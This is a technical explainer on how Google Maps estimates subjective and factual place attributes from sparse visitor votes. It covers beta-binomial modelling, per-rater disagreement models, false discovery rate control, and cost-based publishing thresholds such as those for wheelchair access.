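Most places on Google Maps get far fewer than 90 votes on an attribute. At the time of the 2019 study, the map had over 50 million places and over 70 attributes. It had 265 million pairs of a place and an attribute, only a fraction of the possible combinations. Just 13 percent of those pairs, or about 34 million, had any votes, and about half of the 34 million had exactly one.

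Kobren and colleagues therefore start by predicting each place's yes rate from other information, such as the text of the place's website. They express the prediction as a probability distribution over possible yes rates and update it as votes arrive.

### From votes to a range of yes rates

Suppose k visitors answer a question about a place, and Y of them say yes. If the visitors answer independently and the place's true yes rate is θ, the number of "yes" votes follows a binomial distribution:

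P(Y | k, θ) = C(k, Y) × θ^Y × (1 − θ)^(k − Y),

where C(k, Y) is the number of ways to choose which Y of the k visitors said yes.

Nobody knows θ, so the model describes it with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers fix the curve. The mean, μ, is the best single guess at the yes rate, and the strength, τ, is how firmly the model holds that guess:

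θ ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ).

The strength works like a number of votes already counted. If μ = 0.8 and τ = 10 for "romantic" at a candlelit bar, the distribution is Beta(8, 2), as though eight of ten earlier visitors had said yes. New votes are simply added to these counts:

θ | votes ~ Beta(μτ + Y, (1 − μ)τ + k − Y).

If two visitors to the bar then say yes and one says no, Beta(8, 2) becomes Beta(10, 3). The new mean is 10/13, or 0.77, which lies between the original guess of 0.80 and the yes rate of 0.67 among the three new votes. The same votes would have moved a weaker guess further.

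| Strength τ | Before the votes | After two "yes" and one "no" | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(0.8, 0.2) | Beta(2.8, 1.2) | 0.70 |
| 10 | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(10, 3) | 0.77 |
| 100 | Beta(80, 20) | Beta(82, 21) | 0.80 |

The update takes two additions, so Google can use new votes without retraining the model, which would take a lot of computation on a map of this size.

The width of the beta distribution shows how uncertain the estimate of the yes rate θ is, while θ itself shows how divided the visitors are. A wide distribution therefore doesn't mean that visitors disagree. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 100, the distribution is narrow, and visitors probably split about evenly. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 1, it is wide, and yes rates near 0 and 1 are the most plausible. This might describe wheelchair access at an entrance that nobody has checked. Two "yes" votes would raise the mean to 0.83 when τ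 = 1, but only to 0.51 when τ = 100.

### Learning the mean and the strength

A neural network predicts μ and τ for every pair. In training, Kobren and colleagues adjust the network to make the votes that visitors actually cast as probable as possible. Averaging the binomial formula over all values of θ gives the probability of a set of votes:

P(Y | k, μ, τ) = C(k, Y) × B(μτ + Y, (1 − μ)τ + k − Y) / B(μτ, (1 − μ)τ),

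where B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b) / Γ(a + b).

The formula is easier to follow one vote at a time. Under Beta(8, 2), the first visitor says yes with probability 8/10. That vote raises the count to nine yes votes out of eleven, so the second visitor says yes with probability 9/11, and the third then says no with probability 2/12. The "no" could have come first, second or third, so the probability of two yes votes and one no is 3 × 8/10 × 9/11 × 2/12, or about 0.33. A network that had predicted μ = 0.2 with the same strength would have given these votes a probability of 0.11, and training would push its prediction upwards. Resnick and colleagues similarly combine a panel's votes by calculating the probability of the next vote from the anonymous votes so far.

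A single vote contains no information about τ, because the probability that one visitor says yes is μ whatever the strength. About half of the pairs with votes therefore can't help the network learn how sure to be. With two votes, the probability that both are "yes" is

μ × (μτ + 1) / (τ + 1).

For μ = 0.8, the probability that two visitors to the same place both vote yes is 0.72 if τ = 1, 0.65 if τ = 10 and 0.64 if τ = 100. The network learns the strength τ from such differences. If two visitors to the same place agree more often than a fixed yes rate of 0.8 would predict, yes rates must vary among places with similar network inputs, and τ should be low.

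### Evidence from websites and from other attributes

The network's main input is text from a place's homepage and other web pages, plus descriptive tags from Google. The phrase "wine list", for example, is good evidence that a restaurant serves alcohol. The network converts each word into 285 numbers, adds them up across words, takes square roots so that long pages don't dominate, and passes the result through five layers of 500 units. The output is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the place. Each attribute has its own two branches, which turn the embedding into μ and τ.

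Votes on a place's other attributes are a second source of evidence. Kobren and colleagues compared the majority votes for pairs of attributes at the same places. "Serves beer" and "serves wine" usually agreed, while "welcomes children" and "feels upscale" usually disagreed. A few results made little sense, mostly for attributes such as "has car wash" that had very few votes.

The study compares three designs:

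- The multi-task network uses only the text and tags. All attributes share one embedding, so votes about "cozy" can improve the features that the network uses for "romantic".
- The alien vote network also receives the place's votes on its other attributes, which Kobren and colleagues call "alien votes". It joins them to the shared embedding before predicting μ and τ.
- The independent alien vote network has the same inputs but trains a separate network for each attribute. "Romantic" no longer has to share features with "has car wash", but an attribute with few votes can't borrow features from the others.

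Kobren and colleagues measured what the alien votes contribute by training the second network as usual and then setting all the alien votes to zero when testing it. The model labels a place only if it is sure enough that the yes rate is above the cut-off. Without the alien votes, its recall fell from 0.49 to 0.37 when it had no votes on the attribute itself, and from 0.59 to 0.52 when it did. Precision hardly changed. Kobren and colleagues conclude that the text is enough to estimate yes rates and that the alien votes mainly make the model more confident.

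The drop in recall has another possible explanation, because a rise in either τ or μ can bring a place above the cut-off, and recall doesn't separate the two. If votes for "feels upscale" had correctly raised a restaurant's μ for "romantic" from 0.70 to 0.85, the restaurant would also have lost its label when those votes were removed. The study does show that the alien vote network tends to predict higher values of τ than the multi-task network, which supports its explanation. A direct test would compare μ with and without the alien votes at places whose yes rates are well known.

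### What the calibration check covers

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Kobren and colleagues checked calibration on pairs with exactly one vote by grouping them by the predicted probability of a "yes" and comparing the predictions in each group with the share of its pairs that received a "yes". They repeated the check on pairs with two votes, using the probability that both were "yes". The predictions closely matched the frequencies in both checks.

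The first check tests the mean of the yes rates. The second tests their variance, because the probability of two "yes" votes is the mean squared plus the variance. But deciding whether to publish a label requires the probability that θ is above the cut-off, which the mean and variance don't determine. The table shows three groups of places for which the prediction Beta(8, 2) would pass both checks.

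| True yes rates in the group | One vote, "yes" | Two votes, both "yes" | Share of places above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread as Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 87% |
| Half at 0.68, half at 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 39% at 0.65, 61% at 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 61% |

In the third group, the model would assign each place an 87 percent chance of being above the cut-off, but 39 percent of the places would fall just below it. Pairs with three votes would hardly help, because the probability that all three are "yes" is about 0.55 in every group.

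The check also combined all attributes, so yes rates that were too high for "romantic" could have cancelled out rates that were too low for "cash only". It could include only pairs with votes, and 87 percent of the pairs on the map had none. Places without votes may have fewer visitors and shorter websites, which would make them harder to predict.

An evaluator could test the upper tail by choosing 200 places that the model gives an 87 percent chance of being above the cut-off, including some without votes, and collecting 90 votes on each, or 18,000 in total. Some places near the cut-off would still land on the wrong side of it by chance. To allow for this, the evaluator could simulate 90 votes per place from the model's predictions and compare the simulated results with the real ones.

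### Two cafés with the same yes rate

Even a perfectly calibrated yes rate can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose half of a café's visitors are parents with small children and half are couples. The café has a noisy play corner, and 95 percent of the parents call the café cozy but only 37 percent of the couples do, so its yes rate is 0.66. A second café, with no play corner, has the same yes rate because 66 percent of each group call it cozy.

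Anonymous votes are not enough to tell the two cafés apart. A randomly chosen visitor to either one says yes with probability 0.66, so the number of "yes" votes follows the same binomial distribution. After 10,000 votes, the beta distribution would be very narrow and centred near 0.66 for both. But a couple choosing between the cafés would be almost twice as likely to find the second one cozy.

The first café's yes rate also depends on who visits. It would be 0.83 on a Saturday morning, when 80 percent of visitors are parents, and 0.43 on a weekday evening, when 10 percent are. Even if nobody changed their mind, the café would pass the 0.66 cut-off in the morning and fail it in the evening.

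If each vote included the voter's group, ten votes from parents and ten from couples would usually be enough to reveal a difference this large. The model could then use a separate beta distribution for each group. But many pairs have only one vote, so at least one group would have none. As with NUTMEG, the evaluator would also have to know in advance which groups matter. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by modelling each rater individually.

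### One prediction for each rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a network with shared layers that process a text and a separate final layer for each rater. Training on a rater's answers adjusts both that rater's final layer and the shared layers, so the predictions for each rater also draw on texts that the others labelled. The trained network can then predict how each rater would label a text that none of them has seen.

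A neural network that predicts each rater's answer was tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. The 18 raters had each labelled about 4,800 posts on average as hate speech or not. The network predicted all 18 answers to a new post and took the majority, which matched the human majority slightly better than a network trained directly on majority votes (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.57). It took 22 minutes to train, about two minutes longer than the majority-vote network. Training a separate network for each rater took 158 minutes and gave a lower F1 of 0.54. The spread of the predicted answers also followed the raters' disagreement more closely than standard measures of a network's uncertainty did.

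To get a yes rate from such a network, an evaluator should average the raters' predicted probabilities. Counting each rater's most likely answer can give a badly wrong rate. If each of the 18 raters has a 60 percent chance of saying yes, the most likely answer is "yes" for all of them, so counting would give a yes rate of 100 percent instead of 60 percent.

The method needs many votes from each person. On the GoEmotions dataset, it beat the ordinary network on only two of six emotions. Of the 82 raters, 29 had provided fewer than 1,000 labels each, and six of those had provided fewer than 100. With only the 53 more active raters, the method did better on four of the six emotions, though most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Dropping the less active raters discards their opinions, which the method was meant to preserve.

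### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses predictions for individual raters to let an evaluator choose whose opinions count. Its example dataset contains 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters each rated at least 20 comments and gave their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, and whether they were parents.

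Far too many people took part for each to have a separate final layer. The model instead represents each rater by 32 numbers learned from that person's ratings, along with information about the person's groups. It combines these with a representation of the comment, much as a film recommendation system combines users and films. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that short lists of numbers make it possible to model thousands of raters with few labels each.

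An evaluator then specifies a jury, such as six parents and six people without children. The software draws 100 such juries from the real raters, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. The evaluator can also see how often such juries reach different verdicts. For "cozy", an evaluator could compare a jury of parents with a jury of couples, if enough of both had rated other places.

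The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on comments it had not seen in training. The error was 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups, and 0.90 for an ordinary model that made one prediction per comment. Adding the raters' groups therefore helped a little, and adding their individual identities helped considerably more. The ordinary model was also much less accurate for Black raters (an error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. The full model also predicted the average rating by ten people more accurately, with an error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model.

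Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the juries of 16 of them. These juries changed about 14 percent of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed than about the others.

If a jury's members match a café's visitors, their average prediction estimates the visitors' yes rate, but if the evaluator gives extra seats to people whom a comment insults, the result reflects a decision about who should have a say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats jury learning as the second kind, a way to give chosen people authority over the answer rather than to collect evidence about a fact. A company that publishes a jury's verdict should therefore also publish the jury's make-up, as Gordon and colleagues recommend.

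### The cost in votes and privacy

The method that Kobren and colleagues use protects voters' anonymity and needs no minimum number of votes per person. Both are useful on a public map. A visitor who had answered 30 questions would not have rated most of the 70 attributes. By contrast, *QuMAB* (2025), which proposes a model of individual raters, includes a new dataset of people's impressions of city streets with 4,300 labels per person. At ten seconds per label, that is about 12 hours of work for each rater.

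The model has to store, in some form, what each person tends to think, which creates a privacy problem. Davani and colleagues consider this especially sensitive for hate speech. Gordon and colleagues note that a diverse jury may require private information, such as jurors' sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover from the data. They suggest warning raters of this risk and using techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person.

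### Whether groups can stand in for individuals

If age, gender and similar attributes predicted people's answers well, a map company could avoid tracking individuals. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets in which 2,614 raters judged qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an anonymous number identifying the rater.

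For raters whose other answers were in the training data, the four attributes improved predictions somewhat, and the rater number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the rater number alone. For new raters, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues traced the apparent benefit of the attributes to raters with a unique combination of them. The combination served as an ID number for these raters, so the model learned their personal habits. Predictions hardly improved for raters with common combinations. Unique combinations are also a privacy risk. Five age bands, three genders, five racial groups and four levels of education make 300 combinations, so a dataset of a few hundred raters would include many who could be identified without a name or number.

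In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about how informative such attributes are. They used more attributes, including political ideology, sexuality and, depending on the dataset, income, religion or parenthood. Their method learns similar representations for people who label texts alike. It predicted individual answers with an F1 of 0.73 for hate speech and 0.65 for toxicity, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for a network with a separate final layer for each rater.

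These results are inconclusive. Zhang and Çöltekin divided their data by text, so nearly all of the raters in the hate speech test, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test, also appeared in the training data. Adding attributes makes more combinations unique to one rater, so the model may again have used them to identify individual raters. The comparison also favours the attributes because, as Zhang and Çöltekin point out, separate final layers do poorly when each rater has only about 20 labels. A fairer test would compare the attributes with a short learned representation of each rater, and use raters who were absent from the training data.

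*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests a model that uses demographic groups on both familiar and new raters. The model performed as well as jury learning or better on both, and trained about twice as fast. However, the evaluation averaged the predictions for each text before scoring them. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so the result doesn't show that the model could predict a particular new rater's answers.

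### Fewer votes per rater

Large language models can work with fewer answers from each person. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) trained a model first on other datasets in which people disagreed, and then on the dataset in question. To predict a rater's answer to a new item, they gave the model the item along with examples of that rater's past answers. About 16 to 35 examples fit, depending on the dataset. To estimate the spread of opinion about an item, they combined the predictions for its individual raters.

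Their system was the overall winner of a 2025 competition on predicting disagreement, which had one task for individual answers and another for the proportions of answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team also derived its proportions from individual predictions.

Sorensen and Choi measured what each part of the system contributed. On sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, the average error was 0.156 of the scale's range both with and without demographic information, but it rose to 0.185 when the model had only one past answer. The other three datasets showed the same pattern. Irony was hard to predict even with a rater's past answers. The full system got 28.9 percent of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

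Another approach groups raters by how they vote. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both have labelled, then cluster raters who agree. A network predicts one answer per cluster. This requires anonymous rater IDs but no information about age or background. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, Belay and colleagues report better classification than with majority votes or individual models.

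They scored these predictions against majority votes, so the improvement doesn't show that the clusters represent minority opinions well. They also usually set the number of clusters to the smallest number of raters on any item. If that number were three, the method would produce three clusters whether the raters held two distinct opinions or ten.

Clustering visitors would be difficult on Google Maps because two visitors can be compared only if they have rated the same places, and most pairs have probably rated none in common. A company could instead recruit 50 parents and 50 couples in one city, with their consent, and have them visit and rate the same 20 cafés. Their answers would show which attributes need separate yes rates for parents and couples. For the other attributes, the company could keep using anonymous votes and a single rate.

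## Publishing labels with a controlled share of errors

A model of yes rates produces a range of plausible values for each place, but a map has to show a label or leave a blank. Kobren and colleagues make that choice with two numbers. One is the yes-rate cut-off of 0.66, and the other is a confidence level of 95 percent. For each pair of a place and an attribute, the software does one of three things:

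- It answers "yes" if there is at least a 95 percent chance that the yes rate is 0.66 or higher.
- It answers "no" if there is at least a 95 percent chance that the yes rate is 0.34 or lower.
- It gives no answer in all other cases.

A blank can therefore mean either that the model has too little data about a place, which a few more votes could fix, or that visitors are evenly split, in which case no number of votes will produce a label.

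### How many votes the candlelit bar needs

The candlelit bar from the last section had the distribution Beta(10, 3) for "romantic" after its first three votes. The chance that its yes rate exceeds 0.66 is the area under that curve to the right of 0.66. For whole-number counts, this area has a convenient equivalent. It is the chance that 12 visitors (10 + 3 − 1), each with a 0.66 probability of saying yes, cast fewer than ten "yes" votes:

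P(θ > 0.66) = 1 − (0.120 + 0.042 + 0.007) = 0.83,

where the three numbers in brackets are the chances of exactly 10, 11 and 12 "yes" votes. Since 0.83 is below 0.95, the bar gets no label, although its estimated yes rate of 0.77 is well above the cut-off.

| Further votes | Distribution | Mean yes rate | Chance of being above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(10, 3) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | Beta(13, 3) | 0.81 | 0.93 |
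| 4 yes | Beta(14, 3) | 0.82 | 0.947 |
| 5 yes | Beta(15, 3) | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 5 yes, 1 no | Beta(15, 4) | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 8 yes, 1 no | Beta(18, 4) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Five more visitors must all say yes before the bar gets its label, and a single "no" raises the requirement to eight. Places just above the cut-off need many more votes. If the estimated yes rate were 0.70, it would take the equivalent of roughly 350 votes to reach 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above the cut-off.

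### Why the expected share of errors stays under 5 percent

Call a "yes" label wrong if the place's yes rate is below the cut-off, and let eᵢ be the model's probability that label i is wrong. Assume that these probabilities are calibrated. If the company publishes D labels, the expected number of wrong ones is the sum of their probabilities, and

expected false discovery rate = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_D) / D.

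Every published label has an eᵢ of at most 0.05, so the average can't exceed 0.05. *A Bayesian model selection approach for identifying differentially expressed transcripts* (Papastamoulis and Rattray, 2014) uses the same formula to decide which gene products differ between two biological samples.

The formula doesn't require errors to be independent. If the network overrates every place whose website mentions candles, the errors come in clusters, but their expected number is still the sum of the error probabilities. Clustering does make the actual share of errors less predictable. An expected error rate of 5 percent could mean 20 percent on one map in four and none on the rest.

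Calibration matters much more. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) warns that models of this kind can be quite sensitive to wrong assumptions about how the quantities they estimate are distributed. The Google study's calibration checks cover the mean and variance of the yes rates, which don't determine the chance that a rate is above 0.66, as the last section showed.

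If the model is calibrated, the rule is stricter than it needs to be, because it holds every label to a limit that only the average has to meet. Suppose ten places have these chances of being above the cut-off:

| Place | Chance of being above 0.66 | Chance of error | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.8% |
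| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 3.0% |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 5.0% |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 8.7% |

Google's rule labels the first five places, with an expected error rate of 2.2 percent. Papastamoulis and Rattray propose going down the list while the average in the last column stays within the target, which gives eight labels. They had found that a separate limit for each item kept errors well below the target but sometimes missed many real differences. The two rules differ only in where they stop. Both publish the items with the lowest chance of error first, which *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) describes as the optimal approach.

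On a map with many attributes, the averaging rule allows labels with a high chance of error if enough labels with a low chance offset them. If 900 "cash only" labels each have a 1 percent chance of error and 100 "romantic" labels each have a 41 percent chance, the average is 5 percent. A company that uses this rule should therefore apply it to each attribute separately. Google's stricter rule doesn't have this problem if the model is calibrated for each attribute.

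### What the confidence filter costs

Kobren and colleagues scored several versions of their model against the gold labels. These are results after the models had taken visitors' votes into account:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with the 95 percent filter | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Same model without the filter | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Raw vote shares | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
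| Raw vote shares, at least three votes | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The best model is the independent alien vote network. Without the filter, it labels every place whose mean yes rate is above 0.66. The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the same as the F1 in the X-ray study.

For every 1,000 pairs whose gold label is "yes", the model without the filter finds 800 and adds about 99 wrong labels. With the filter, it finds 590 and adds about 38. The filter therefore removes about 61 wrong labels and 210 correct ones, or more than three correct labels for every wrong one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong label does, which the F-score doesn't measure.

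Raw vote shares are an easier baseline to beat. This method labels a place if more than 66 percent of its votes are "yes", so a single "yes" is enough if nobody else has voted. It would find 610 of the 1,000 pairs and add about 83 wrong labels. The filtered model finds nearly as many with less than half the errors, which is good evidence that text and related attributes help. Requiring at least three votes hardly improves precision, perhaps because two "yes" votes out of three still pass, at 67 percent.

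### How well the test supports "tunable precision"

Kobren and colleagues say their method has tunable precision, meaning that whoever runs the map can achieve a chosen error rate. The seven filtered versions of their models had precisions between 0.94 and 0.97, and the researchers conclude that they can control precision accurately.

However, they tested only one setting of the filter. Showing that the filter controls the share of errors would require testing several targets, such as 80, 90 and 99 percent, and checking whether the share of errors changes to match. Precision falls when the filter is off, but that version has no stated target to compare with 0.89. The closeness to 95 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a calibrated model that holds every label to a 5 percent limit should have an average error below 5 percent, not exactly at it.

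The larger problem is that the guarantee and the test are about different things. The guarantee concerns the share of labelled places whose yes rate is above 0.66. The test measures the share that a majority of three vetted workers approved. Suppose that workers answer as visitors do, and compare two lists:

- Every place on the first list has a yes rate of 0.85. All the labels are correct under the guarantee, and panels of three would approve 94 percent of them.
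- On the second list, 83 percent of places have a yes rate of 0.99 and 17 percent have a yes rate of 0.60. Panels would again approve 94 percent, but 17 percent of the labels are wrong under the guarantee, more than three times the permitted share.

A measured precision of 94 percent can't distinguish these lists. It also combines factual and subjective attributes. If four fifths of the labels were factual, a precision of 98 percent on those and only 78 percent on the subjective labels would give 94 percent overall.

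The second list also shows that Kobren and colleagues are only partly right to reply that their test is conservative for subjective attributes. The test is too harsh on places above 0.66 and too lenient on those between 0.50 and 0.66, so whether it is conservative overall depends on how many published labels fall in each range. If the model is calibrated, few published labels fall below 0.66 and the test is conservative, but the model's calibration is what is in doubt.

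Simulations confirm that the direction of the errors in the checking data matters. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) simulated methods that use a checked sample to decide which items to select. Adding random errors that averaged zero to the sample made the methods too cautious, and they lost over 20 percent of their power to find good items. When the errors made the recorded values too high, the false discovery rate rose well above its target. Workers who judge bars from flattering photographs might make errors that are too high in the same way.

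The guarantee is also weaker for visitors than "95 percent" suggests. If every labelled place had a yes rate of exactly 0.66 and the model's estimates were exact, all the labels would count as correct, even though about a third of visitors would disagree with each one. A company could reasonably tell the public, at most, that it is 95 percent sure at least two thirds of visitors would agree with a label.

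### Controlling errors without trusting the model's confidence

Newer methods use a sample of checked labels instead of assuming calibration. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) starts by having people check some of the software's labels and recording the software's confidence in those it got wrong.

Suppose people check 500 labels and find 100 wrong. Among 1,000 new labels from the same source, about 200 should be wrong too. A company considers publishing the 400 new labels about which its software is most confident. If the software's confidence was in the same range for 10 of the 100 known mistakes, then about 10 percent of the 200 new mistakes, or 20, should be among those 400, an error rate of 5 percent. Under this method, the company publishes the longest list whose estimated error rate, after a small correction for the limited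 size of the checked sample, stays within the target.

Huang and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors then stays within the target, however poor the software's confidence scores are. Poor scores only make the list shorter. In one test, a DeepSeek model answered hard mathematics problems, with a target of 5 percent. The share of wrong answers was 4.72 percent among those their method accepted, compared with 11.32 percent for a rival method.

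A checked sample for "romantic" needs a yes rate for each place, because the label has no single right answer as a mathematics problem does. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) provide a version of the method that selects items whose unknown value exceeds a chosen number, and they apply it to hiring and drug discovery. For Google, the value would be the yes rate and the number would be 0.66. Collecting 90 votes on each of 500 places would take 45,000 votes, which is modest for a company of that size. Choosing the places at random from all those that might get a label would be harder, since many of them have hardly any visitors to ask.

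An evaluator should also check whether a guarantee limits errors as a share of the whole dataset or of the model's labels alone. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) send the items a model is least certain about to experts, and guarantee with high probability that errors make up no more than a chosen share of the whole dataset. If experts label 900 of 1,000 places and the model labels 100, a limit of 5 percent allows 50 errors, and all 50 could be among the model's labels, making half of them wrong. This guarantee suits someone who will use the whole dataset, but it doesn't control the false discovery rate of the model's own labels.

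### Setting the cut-off from the cost of a mistake

Kobren and colleagues do not derive 0.66 or 95 percent from costs, but an evaluator can. Suppose that publishing a wrong label does c times as much harm as leaving out a correct one. If P is the probability that the label is correct, publishing has an expected cost of c × (1 − P), and leaving a blank has an expected cost of P. Publishing is better when

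P > c / (c + 1).

Papastamoulis and Rattray give the same threshold. More generally, *A Bayesian discovery procedure* (Guindani, Müller and Zhang, 2009) shows that weighing true positives against false positives leads to a threshold on the probability.

| Harm of a wrong label relative to a missing one | Publish if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
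| 50 | 98% |

Google's 95 percent confidence level is therefore right if a wrong label does 19 times as much harm as a missing one. But the measured results suggest that the filter as a whole was worth using if a wrong label does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a missing one, since it removed about 210 correct labels and 61 wrong ones.

A "romantic" label harms the visitors who disagree with it. Suppose a visitor who agrees with the label gains one unit and a visitor who disagrees loses c units. At a place with yes rate θ, the average gain per visitor is θ − c × (1 − θ), which is positive when θ > c / (c + 1). The same formula therefore gives the cut-off for the yes rate, and a cut-off of 0.66 corresponds to a loss about twice as large as the gain.

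On the invented map, a cut-off of 0.66 keeps 40 places with a yes rate of 0.95 and 40 with a rate of 0.66. If one person visits each place, about 64 will be pleased and 16 disappointed. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 keeps only the first group, leaving 38 pleased and 2 disappointed. The higher cut-off might suit a couple choosing where to get engaged, but a tourist with a free evening would probably prefer the longer list. Kobren and colleagues mention 0.9 as a possible cut-off for romantic places.

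If these gains and losses are the only ones that matter, the company doesn't need the 95 percent filter for "romantic". The expected result depends only on the mean yes rate, so the candlelit bar, with a mean of 0.77, should get its label without more votes. The filter makes sense only if a label below the cut-off does extra harm, for example because the company has promised that most visitors will agree with its labels.

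Many systems effectively use a cut-off of one half. *Mining Subjective Properties on the Web* describes Surveyor, which infers the dominant opinion from what people write online about things such as animals and cities. It matched the dominant opinion of crowd workers on 77 percent of 500 test cases, and on 87 percent of the cases where the workers largely agreed. A cut-off of one half is reasonable if disappointing one visitor matters no more than pleasing another.

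"Wheelchair-accessible entrance" needs a higher threshold because a wrong label can ruin someone's day. In *Find wheelchair accessible places with Google Maps* (2020), Blair-Goldensohn, a Google engineer who has used a wheelchair since 2009, describes travelling somewhere new and then getting stuck outside, or being unable to sit with family or reach the restroom. *Free-Will vs Free-Wheel* (2025), a study of wheelchair users' needs, notes that a single step can leave them stranded. If a wrong label does 50 times as much harm as a missing one, the threshold for publishing is 98 percent.

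That 98 percent must be the probability that the entrance is accessible, not the probability that most visitors would say so. According to Google's guidance, an entrance with only revolving doors does not qualify. Visitors on foot might well call it accessible, and a model trained on their votes could give that wrong label a high probability. Before relying on any confidence level for this attribute, the company should measure a random sample of the doorways its software has labelled.

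Leaving a blank also does harm, because for some people it has much the same effect as a "no". *Access Survey Results 2025* (2026), from the British disability charity Euan's Guide, draws on answers from over 4,400 people, most of them disabled. When they can't find access information about a venue, 42 percent avoid it because they assume it is inaccessible, 53 percent phone or email, and 18 percent take a chance and go.

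This is a reason to set the threshold for "no" separately instead of mirroring the one for "yes". Google Maps also shows when a place has no accessible entrance. A wrong "no" turns people away from somewhere they could have gone, but it doesn't leave anyone who has already committed to a plan stuck outside. If a wrong "no" does five times as much harm as a missing "no", the threshold for publishing a "no" is 83 percent.

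For a fact like this, the company can also pay somebody to check. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which software either sends a support request to a team or passes it to a person, and judges the decisions by their total cost. Suppose that checking an entrance costs a fifth as much as a missing label, and that a wrong "yes" costs 50 times as much as a missing label. Checking is then the cheapest option when the probability of access is between 20 and 99.6 percent. Above that range it is cheaper to publish "yes", and below it, to leave the label blank.

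## Scoring against the spread of opinion and against human panels

A model might predict that 77 percent of visitors will call one bar romantic and 99 percent will say the same of another. A gold label only marks each bar as romantic or not, so the difference between the two predictions doesn't affect the score. An evaluator who has several votes per bar can instead compare each prediction with the share of visitors who said yes.

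### Precision and recall without a correct answer

Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, extend the usual scores with fuzzy sets, to which an item can belong by degrees. A place with a yes rate of 0.66 belongs to the set of romantic places to degree 0.66. If qᵢ is the prediction for place i and θᵢ is its yes rate, their overlap is the smaller of the two. Then

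soft precision = Σ min(qᵢ, θᵢ) / Σ qᵢ,

soft recall = Σ min(qᵢ, θᵢ) / Σ θᵢ,

soft F1 = 2 × Σ min(qᵢ, θᵢ) / Σ (qᵢ + θᵢ).

These formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when every prediction and yes rate is 0 or 1. The table gives the scores for one place with a yes rate of 0.66.

| Prediction | Overlap | Soft precision | Soft recall | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
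| 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Predictions that are too high reduce precision, and predictions that are too low reduce recall. Soft precision means little on its own, because software that predicted 0.01 for every place would score close to 1.

If software publishes plain labels, each labelled place has a prediction of 1, so soft precision is the average yes rate of those places. On the invented map that is 0.72, the same as precision against one random rater. If the software instead published the exact yes rates of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.40, its soft precision would be 1, although visitors would disagree about the places as much as before.

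Harju and Mesaros tested the scores on software that detects 17 kinds of sound in recordings. Up to 50 crowd workers had contributed to the label for each second of audio. The usual evaluation counts a sound as present if its soft label is above 0.5. Six of the 17 sounds were above 0.5 in too few seconds, so the evaluation left them out. It could also leave out an attribute if there are few places where more than half of visitors think it applies.

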